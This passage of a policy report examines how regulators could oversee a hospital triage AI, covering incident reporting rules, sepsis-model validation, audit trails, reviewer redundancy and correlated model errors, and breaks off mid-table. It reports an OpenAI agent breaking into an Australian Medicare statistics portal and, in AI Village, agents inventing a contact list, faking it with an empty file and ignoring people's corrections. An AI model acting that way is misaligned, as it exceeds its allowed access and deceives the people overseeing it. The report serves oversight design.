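The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a pool of this kind for decades. Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, which include some near misses.

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, little more than one report per device over 14 years. A system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their table doesn't support this, because the four largest product categories contain only 82%.

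A device may have many reports because its manufacturer is unusually diligent or because more people use it, rather than because it is dangerous. Some users of the glucose monitor reported errors they had caused themselves, for instance by using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

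The reports also omit much of what an investigator needs. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32% have no date, compared with 22% for medical devices generally. Only two reports record a death, and in both the family or the company said the device was not responsible.

Better forms would not fix one problem that Babic and colleagues identify. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but no single case proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. A system that collects reports of individual incidents would therefore miss this fault. The researchers suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which customers use the device. These reports would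 at least help the FDA decide where to look, though they would rely on manufacturers noticing the changes.

### One hospital system's check on a vendor

A hospital can find a group-level fault by comparing the predictions with its own patients' outcomes. The best-known example involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sold the model to hundreds of US hospitals and has since revised it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had based the earlier version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

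*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. A value of 0.63 means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

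At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and about one alert in eight was correct.

The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls a definition based on billing codes imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. This makes a prediction look accurate without helping the doctor.

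Other sites' results varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, covering a total of 922,754 people or hospital stays, and found an average of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on the average could therefore have badly misjudged how well the model worked for its own patients.

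Epic released a second version in 2022, which each customer can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients, and did better at every site. False alarms are still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

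The sites also needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If a regulator had imposed Emory's threshold everywhere, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. The researchers analysed each site's records separately and then compared the results, so no patient data left any of the four systems. A regulator of the triage agent could do the same instead of building a central store of medical records.

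Local checking also has limits. The 2026 study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. All four sites also had researchers who could run such a test, but many small hospitals don't.

A published finding also does not reach everyone who needs it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

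### Who has to report, and how fast

Most reporting duties cover serious incidents, so they would not have required any hospital to report the sepsis model's poor average performance. The table compares the main rules for AI in Europe and in two US states with the FDA's older rules for devices.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The national market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
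| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: "critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers: safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers: deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | The FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |

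Under the AI Act, "provider" roughly means the developer. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and it can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident. In principle, these rules cover most of the reporting chain from the hospital to a central pool.

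Nobody can see how well this works until the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. The duty also depends on somebody connecting the harm to the AI system, which was the weakest step in the invented calculation. For the part of the triage agent that counts as a medical device, Article 73 leaves most incidents to medical device law. That law usefully requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. The vendor would have to count incidents across hospitals to comply.

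The state laws have a different purpose. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An error in ranking a patient would ordinarily fall outside it. From 2027, California must also publish an anonymised annual summary of incident reports. Other developers could learn from these reports, but there may be few to summarise because the definition is so narrow.

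### Eighty-eight days in Australia

All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. A case in Australia, which had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents, shows how long that can take. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregated health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

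Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* compiled a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government later released. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency read the email until the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September.

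By the Australian calendar, 88 days passed between the breach and the shutdown. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to send its email, and the shutdown came five days later. A 15-day reporting rule would have required notice by 27 August, two weeks earlier than OpenAI gave it. A 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by almost four weeks. Neither rule would have shortened the time before discovery, which would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely at the time or Services Australia to monitor its own portal.

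Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said it had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." Rules such as Article 73, which allow an incomplete first report, remove much of the excuse for waiting.

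Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Each organisation learned about its own incident, while OpenAI had the records that could show a pattern across all of them. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of these records. To check the results independently, a government would need access to the same records and a comparable budget, or at least the right to test a sample.

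### A near-complete record of share trading

American financial regulators have tried to collect almost everything instead of relying on incident reports. After the 2010 market crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that existing records were not good enough to reconstruct what had happened. In 2012 it ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This database tracks each order for shares or options from the moment a customer places it, through every broker and exchange that handles it, to the final trade. Exchanges and brokers report in standard formats and must synchronise their clocks.

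The record took much longer and cost much more than planned. The exchanges and FINRA did not declare it fully operational until July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the original estimate of its running costs at $55.8 million a year and the 2025 budget at over $248 million. The plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. At that volume, the 2025 budget comes to only about $17 per million records. Actual volumes have been higher, so the cost per record is lower still.

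For that money, regulators can follow trading across markets. FINRA's previous system received nothing directly from the exchanges, so staff had to obtain each exchange's data separately and convert it to a common form. FINRA (2026) told the SEC in a letter that it uses the new record to look for insider trading and for fake orders meant to move prices, and that it now asks brokers for less data. It believes the record has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of misconduct, but it gives no count of cases that regulators would otherwise have missed. The record also doesn't show which trades are illegal. Lanzolla and colleagues report that Nasdaq's own surveillance software can produce hundreds of alerts a second, and that people still have to judge whether flagged trading is manipulation.

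FINRA blames much of the cost and delay on the way the exchanges share control. The 28 participants have one vote each, and major decisions need 19. Because exchanges with the same owner vote together, as few as two groups can block a decision. Eleven years after the first funding proposal, the participants still had no permanent way to divide the cost. FINRA has an interest in the matter, since it has a single vote and oversees the more than 40% of share trading that takes place off the exchanges. But the SEC reached a similar conclusion. In November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of the record and pay for it with money from Congress, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information.

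The record is also becoming less complete. To save money, the SEC has allowed the participants to delete data older than three years and to stop reprocessing most late submissions. It has also removed names, addresses and other personal details. Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet* explains that the system keeps an identifier for each customer across markets, so an analyst can still follow one trader without knowing who it is. To learn the trader's name, regulators have to request it from brokers through an older system.

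A record of the triage agent could use the same method. The vendor and the hospitals would replace each patient's name with a code, and an analyst could check whether a patient the agent ranked as routine at one hospital later arrived at another as an emergency. The record would be comparatively small. At 100 entries each, 100,000 cases a month would produce ten million entries, which equals about 15 seconds of the trading volume the SEC planned for, if that volume were spread evenly over 24 hours. Getting every hospital to use the same codes and record outcomes would be harder. An exchange knows at once whether an order led to a trade, but a hospital may never learn what happened to a patient it sent home.

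## Combining the judgements of several overseers

Even with a pooled record of the triage agent's errors, somebody would have to decide whether the agent was safe enough to stay in use, and that person could be wrong. A second reviewer can prevent some of these mistakes but may add others, depending on what happens when the two disagree.

### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising reviewers who make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a lower office passes the projects it approves to a higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a "polyarchy", a project that one firm rejects can go to another, so one approval is enough.

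Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves a certain kind of project with probability p. If both must approve, the project passes with probability p². If one approval is enough, it passes when the first reviewer approves it, or when the first rejects it and the second approves it, so the probability is p + (1 − p)p = 2p − p².

Suppose two laboratories review every update to the triage agent, and each passes 20% of unsafe updates and rejects 10% of sound ones, with errors independent of the other's. If the vendor needs both approvals, 4% of unsafe updates get through and 19% of sound ones fail. If it needs only one, 36% of unsafe updates get through and 1% of sound ones fail.

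The choice of rule matters only when the laboratories disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or for 32% of unsafe updates and 18% of sound ones. If ten updates in every 100 are unsafe, the laboratories will disagree about 3.2 unsafe updates and 16.2 sound ones. Requiring both approvals is then better if approving an unsafe update does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If half of all updates were unsafe, requiring both would be better even if approving an unsafe update did only 60% as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

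Distributed control can be strict or lenient, depending on how the overseers' decisions are combined. Sah and Stiglitz show that giving each of several bodies a veto over a project has the same result as a hierarchy where every office must approve it. If the health, insurance, data-protection and equality regulators could each block an update, it would have to satisfy all four. By contrast, a vendor that can choose among licensed auditors, or among countries that recognise each other's approvals, needs to satisfy only one.

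Reviewers may also change their standards to suit the arrangement. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers in a polyarchy are stricter than those in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck what they approve and another reviewer has already rejected some of the projects they see. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. But in one worked example where reviewers set their own standards, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half the projects were good. This depends on reviewers gaining from good projects and losing from bad ones, which is truer of an investor than of an auditor paid by the vendor.

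### When reviewers share mistakes

These calculations assume that the two laboratories make mistakes independently. Independence is unlikely if both test the agent on the same old patient records, which might include very few conversations through an interpreter. The correlation r between their judgements ranges from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always agree.

One way to picture r is to imagine that the second laboratory copies the first in a share r of cases and judges independently in the rest. When it copies, both pass an unsafe update with probability p. Otherwise both pass it with probability p². The overall probability is therefore

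rp + (1 − r)p² = p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, both laboratories pass 12% of unsafe updates, three times as many as when they judge independently.

More reviewers of the same kind would help very little. If every additional laboratory copied the first in the same half of cases, at least 10% of unsafe updates would still pass every laboratory. A third laboratory of this kind would reduce the figure from 12% to 10.4%, while a third reviewer with the same error rate but an independent method would reduce it to 2.4%. The vendor's regulator would therefore gain much more from one team that followed patients after their visits than from several more teams that replayed the same records.

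### Landau's case for duplicate agencies

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, defends overlap between government agencies, which administrative reformers often treat as waste. It opens with a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a damaged rudder by using other features of the aircraft. Landau credited the airliner's reliability to its redundancy, meaning that it had more parts than it needed when everything worked. He thought that government agencies could be reliable for the same reason.

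If three offices each independently miss 20% of serious faults in the triage agent, all three will miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time. Landau also argued that duplication helps an organisation notice its own mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as writing that error "could not be detected" in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts." If two offices examine the same update and reach different conclusions, at least one must be wrong, and somebody can investigate.

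But the extra warnings include false ones. If each of the three offices wrongly objects to 10% of sound updates, and their errors are independent, at least one will object to about 27% of them. Staff have to investigate every objection, and if most turn out to be mistaken, staff may start to ignore them.

What the additional office does also matters. Blanken and Lepore's *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* separates "true redundancy" from other arrangements also called redundancy, including "expanded capacity". If two laboratories each test half of the agent's updates, the regulator gets its results sooner, but only one laboratory tests each update.

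Aviation also gives reason for caution about Landau's analogy. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Each system was a backup for the others, but their lines ran close together in the tail. Downer (2009) argues in *When failure is an option* that regulators who rely on redundancy can make poor predictions about how complex machines will perform. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar point about guards at nuclear sites. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes his warning that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact."

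Unlike machine parts, agencies can also react to each other. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, notes that earlier work on redundancy took each agency's behaviour as given. If each of the three offices expects the other two to catch a fault, all three may check less carefully, which would make 20% the wrong figure to multiply.

### Majority votes

A regulator with three reviewers can decide by majority vote, so no single reviewer can block or approve an update alone. Condorcet analysed such votes in 1785. His jury theorem assumes a question with a right answer and voters who judge independently, each with the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If the probability is below one half, a larger group is more likely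 to be wrong.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the laboratories in the example. For three reviewers with r = 0.5, all three are assumed to follow the same judgement in half the cases.

| Rule | Unsafe passed, r = 0 | Sound rejected, r = 0 | Unsafe passed, r = 0.5 | Sound rejected, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% | 12% | 14.5% |
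| Two reviewers, either is enough | 36% | 1% | 28% | 5.5% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% |

A majority of three makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, even with the correlation, but it requires three reviews instead of one. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) treat the size of a committee and the number of members who must agree as choices that depend on the cost of each review and on which kind of mistake is worse.

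Majority voting is a poor way to find a fault that most reviewers would miss. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing that the agent underrates patients who speak through an interpreter. A majority vote among three reviewers will find the fault 35% of the time, and a majority vote among 11 will find it only 25% of the time. If one well-founded objection were enough to start an investigation, the 11 reviewers would catch the fault more than 99% of the time. A regulator might therefore let any reviewer start an investigation but require a majority to withdraw the agent.

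### Whether diverse groups beat expert ones

Condorcet's theorem treats all voters as equally able. In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page asked whether it is better to choose a group of the most able people or a mixed group. They simulated solvers looking for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver could check only the numbers at certain distances ahead, such as 1, 5 and 11 places, and moved whenever it found a higher one. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when none of them could find a higher number.

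Ten solvers picked at random did better on average than the ten with the best individual scores, reaching about 94.5 out of 100 against about 92.6. The best individuals tended to search in similar ways and stop at the same points. Hong and Page also proved that a random group from a large enough pool will beat a group of the best individuals if two conditions hold. No solver ever makes an answer worse, and for any answer short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.

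In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, and argued that a repaired version would be trivial because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. With a large enough pool, the "best" group consists of copies of one solver, while the random group includes, by assumption, someone who can find each next improvement. She also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

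Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that the theorem needed only a small repair. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer ran further simulations in which groups chosen for diversity did better than random ones, which answers Thompson's last objection. But a study Singer published the same year with Patrick Grim and others limits the result. When they replaced the random numbers with smoother patterns, so that skill on one problem carried over to others, groups of the best individuals could do better.

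Testing medical software probably resembles these smoother problems in some ways, since an engineer who has found faults in one triage tool will be better at finding them in the next. Hong and Page's work is still a reason to include a nurse or an interpreter who would look in different places, but it isn't a reason to pick reviewers at random. Their solvers could also all see immediately whether a new answer was better than the old one, an advantage that overseers lack.

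### Disagreements that a vote can't settle

Overseers may disagree because they have different information, and voting doesn't pool that information. Suppose two regulators each know of three injuries that the agent may have caused, with no patient in common, and each would suspend it after five. If they vote without sharing their reports, both will vote to keep it running, but if they share them first, they will count six injuries and suspend it. Each regulator's vote to keep it running was correct on the evidence it had, so adding more voters with equally incomplete evidence wouldn't necessarily help.

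Other disagreements come from different methods. One team may replay old cases while another interviews staff, and the two may reach different conclusions about the same update. It helps if each team finishes its assessment before seeing the other's, because a team that knows the other's answer may stop looking for its own mistakes. The difference between the results can also show where to investigate. If the agent does well on old cases but nurses say it performs badly at night, the old cases may have come mostly from the daytime. Reviewers who use the same method can still differ in strictness, as American bank examiners do, and a regulator who didn't know this could take a lenient reviewer's good rating as evidence that the product behaves well.

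When overseers disagree about values, there may be no right answer for a majority to find. Suppose three regulators are choosing between having nurses check every ranking, making the agent refer more patients, and turning it off at night. Their preferences are as follows.

| Regulator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nurse checks | More referrals | Off at night |
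| Insurance | More referrals | Off at night | Nurse checks |
| Data protection | Off at night | Nurse checks | More referrals |

Two of the three regulators prefer nurse checks to more referrals, two prefer more referrals to turning the agent off at night, and two prefer turning it off at night to nurse checks. Condorcet discovered such cycles too. Whichever option the regulators choose, a majority would prefer something else, and whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. A legislature could set priorities for the regulators, or the regulators could negotiate a compromise, as in Lindblom's mutual adjustment.

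### AI tools that make the same mistakes

Reviewers in separate organisations may still make the same mistakes if they all use language models to read incident reports or check the agent's decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. It used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

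In the first collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

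These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they can't be used as r in the earlier formula. When the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong models always agree. To find r, a regulator would have to know how often the models fail on the same cases. People would not choose wrong answers at random either, because some are more tempting than others. The models in the study are now old, but the pattern is still worrying because overseers will usually want the most accurate models available.

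Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models to grade one another. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. It therefore tends to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and to understate that of stronger ones. If a regulator used an older model to check a newer triage agent, the older model might flag some of the agent's correct decisions as errors and miss the mistakes both models make. A sample of cases whose outcomes doctors had confirmed would help the regulator estimate how often each problem occurs.

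#### Monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can make worse hires when they all use the same algorithm than when they use separate methods, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. Each firm has a reason to adopt the algorithm, but when they all do, no firm separately assesses the good candidates it underrates.

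The same could happen with tools for checking the triage agent. Suppose the best tool misses 10% of faults and five others each miss 20%, independently. Each of five hospitals, considered alone, would do better with the best tool. But if they all use it, all five will miss the same 10% of faults. If each uses a different one of the other five tools, only 0.03% of faults will be missed by all five. The hospitals benefit from this only if one that finds a fault tells the others, so they also need the reporting arrangements for pooling partial views.

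Kim, Garg and colleagues tested some of these ideas with 20 language models, real CVs and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using a mixture of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random, though some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable for the job. When each employer could hire only one person, employers hired the best candidates when they used the latest model from each company, because these models' greater accuracy outweighed the similarity of their errors. Applicants who found jobs ended up with employers they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the most popular applicants had several offers to choose from.

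*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that in the hiring market it models, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, and leaves other models to future work. This is good evidence against assuming that every shared tool is dangerous. The finding is less reassuring for safety checks, because an employer that misses the best candidate can usually hire another good one, but a fault that every reviewer misses reaches patients in all 200 hospitals.

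#### False consensus

Reid and colleagues describe two ways in which AI agents that discuss a question can reach a false consensus. Agents built on the same model may start with the same blind spots. Agents that start with different answers may also move towards the apparent majority view, partly because developers train language models to be agreeable. Each agent that changes its answer to match the majority makes that majority look stronger to the rest.

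They suggest hiding the agents' answers from one another at first, changing the order in which they speak, limiting how much of the discussion they can see, and adding an agent whose job is to disagree. They also recommend using a mixture of models, but one of their examples shows that this may not be enough. In mid-2025, four agents from several companies were organising an event in an online experiment called AI Village. One of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The companies had trained the models separately, but the mistake spread through the file system the agents shared.

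### Experiments with central and distributed groups

In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns on Group Performance* (1951), the psychologist Harold Leavitt tested how the structure of a group affects its work. He put 100 male students into groups of five, separated them with partitions and let them pass written notes only along certain routes. Each student received a card with five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared. Each group did this 15 times.

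In Leavitt's "wheel" groups, four students could write only to a fifth in the middle. In the "circle", each could write to two neighbours and nobody was in charge. The wheel groups' fastest correct solutions took about 32 seconds on average, compared with about 50 for the circle groups, which also sent more messages and made more mistakes. Students in the circle enjoyed the task more, while those on the edge of the wheel had little to do. Later experiments used harder problems, such as multi-step arithmetic, and a 1964 review by Marvin Shaw found that less centralised groups were usually faster on these. One likely reason is that the person in the middle had too much to read and work out.

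Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made similar comparisons with AI agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave single agents and groups similar computing budgets. In centralised groups, one agent divided up the work and checked the results. In decentralised groups, the agents debated until they agreed. The table shows the average share of tasks that single agents and groups completed.

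| Tasks | One agent | Centralised group | Decentralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |
| All six sets | 47% | 46% | 48% |

The two kinds of group performed similarly on most tasks, and the type of task mattered much more. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another read the news, so both kinds of group did far better than a single agent. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and the groups used much of their budget dividing work that one agent could finish in three steps.

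In a third kind of group, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. These groups completed only 37% of tasks. The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in such groups and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, but these figures come from an analysis of the computing work in the agents' logs. The separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the centralised groups failed about as many as a single agent. The separate agents never voted, so their poor result isn't evidence against Condorcet's theorem.

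Coordination took many extra rounds of reasoning in both main designs. Centralised groups needed about 28 rounds per task and decentralised groups about 26, compared with seven for a single agent. Larger teams may use some resources more efficiently up to a point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the least text per agent in teams of about eight, though this is weak evidence about the quality of their work. Kim, Gu and colleagues used only 20 tasks per test for two of their six sets, so small differences there may be due to chance. All their models are from 2025 or earlier.

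Leavitt's students and these AI agents worked in groups that shared a goal, on tasks where the experimenter knew the right answer and nobody outside the group gained by misleading them. A regulator of the triage agent judges somebody else's product, often with evidence from the vendor, and may never learn whether it judged correctly. It also needs legal authority to act on its decision, and hospitals may change how they use the agent in response. The experiments are therefore more useful for organising a team of analysts inside a regulator than for dividing powers between regulators. A team reading thousands of independent incident reports could split them up as the financial agents did, but a team tracing a single patient's case through the vendor, a hospital and an insurer might do better with one person following the whole case.

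## Correcting oversight in small steps

Some of a regulator's rules for the triage agent will turn out to be wrong, however it combines its reviewers' judgements. The regulator can find and fix them through incremental correction. It changes a rule a little, compares what happens with what would probably have happened anyway, and then keeps, extends or reverses the change. Lindblom's argument for small steps assumes that officials can learn from each one, which is possible only under certain conditions.

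### What a regulator needs to learn from a change

Suppose 1% of patients return as emergencies within a week of getting a low ranking from the agent, and a new setting would cut these returns by a fifth. A hospital with 500 cases a month would then see four such returns a month instead of five. If one hospital tried the setting alone, the difference would take about 16 months to reach twice the usual random variation. If 20 hospitals tried it while the other 180 kept the old setting, that would take about a month.

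The 180 other hospitals also show what would have happened without the change. If winter illness raised returns everywhere by a third, the 20 trial hospitals would go from 100 returns a month to about 107 despite the better setting. A regulator who looked only at the trial hospitals would conclude that the setting had failed, but the other hospitals would have 133 returns for the same number of patients.

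This comparison is reliable only if the two groups have no other important differences and don't affect each other. If the trial hospitals send more patients to the shared specialist clinics, patients from the other hospitals will wait longer, and the new setting will look better than it is. National Affairs' *Can Government Replicate Success?* warns that it is very hard to tell which policy caused which result even with well-separated groups and advanced methods.

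Governments already run local trials of policies. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) cites a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 local pilot schemes in the UK in the previous five years. One scheme paid pupils in 15 areas to stay in school, and another provided advisers in eight areas to help single parents find work. Officials chose areas that would allow a proper comparison or show how local conditions affected the outcome. The survey raised the concern that the UK would soon run out of areas unaffected by other pilots.

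An organisation can also compare an AI system with its staff before using it. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a lender whose risk team ran 100 existing client files through a new lending model. Relationship managers compared the results with their judgements, and the team investigated each disagreement, since the model's result might reflect something the managers had missed. The lender approved the model only when it understood the disagreements, and repeated the sampling after launch. A hospital could do this with 100 old referrals whenever the vendor updates the triage agent. The method works for common errors, but a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100.

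The regulator must also be able to reverse a change. The vendor can reinstall last month's software overnight, but a hospital that has dismissed its triage nurses can't rehire them as quickly, and reversing the change doesn't help patients whom a bad setting has already harmed.

### Which of Lindblom's claims survive a formal test

Lindblom made his argument in prose, so it was hard to tell exactly what it assumed. Bendor (1995) expressed it as a mathematical model in *A Model of Muddling Through*. In each period, a decision-maker with limited knowledge chooses between the current policy and one alternative that comes from outside the model. Bendor asked whether it helps to work on the same problem repeatedly, to have several decision-makers work on it, and to consider only small changes.

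The first two claims hold if policies in different fields don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways, but they fail under other realistic kinds of conflict. In an invented example, each revision by the health regulator raises patient safety by two points but lowers the affordability of insurance by three, while each revision by the insurance regulator raises affordability by two points but lowers safety by three. After ten revisions each, safety and affordability are both ten points lower, although every revision achieved its regulator's aim. More steps and more regulators would speed up the decline.

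Lindblom's best-known claim, that small changes are better than large ones, held up even less well. Bendor found it invalid in many plausible situations. Suppose a small change is equally likely to make things better or worse by one point, and the regulator predicts which correctly 90% of the time. If the regulator adopts only the changes it expects to help, it gains an average of 0.4 points per change considered. A large change is equally likely to make things better or worse by ten points, but the regulator predicts which correctly only 60% of the time. It then gains an average of one point per change considered, so the large changes are worth more even though the regulator understands them less well.

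The result reverses if most large changes are bad. When only one in five is an improvement, the same regulator loses two points per attempt. Small steps therefore make most sense where existing policy is already fairly good, which was also one of Dror's conditions. A regulator that has just written its first rules for a new kind of AI system has little reason to assume that those rules are fairly good.

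Small steps can also miss a useful remedy. *Jonathan Bendor* (Clausen, 2015) gives Bendor's hypothetical example of a hospital whose patients miss appointments. The hospital makes a typical small correction when it finds that reminders work better 24 hours ahead than 72. It also learns that many patients have no childcare, so it copies an idea from exercise clubs and opens a crèche. Adjusting the timing of the reminders would not have led to this remedy.

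In practice, policy doesn't move in steady small steps. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that incrementalism fails empirical tests because it explains why officials start from existing policy but not how they choose the adjustment. If each year's budget were last year's plus many small independent changes, very large changes would be rare. In US budgets, they found long periods of little change and more very large changes than this would produce.

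### How a search can stop at a poor solution

A regulator who accepts only improvements may stop well short of the best rule. Suppose the triage agent has nine caution settings, each with a different overall score for patients and hospitals.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
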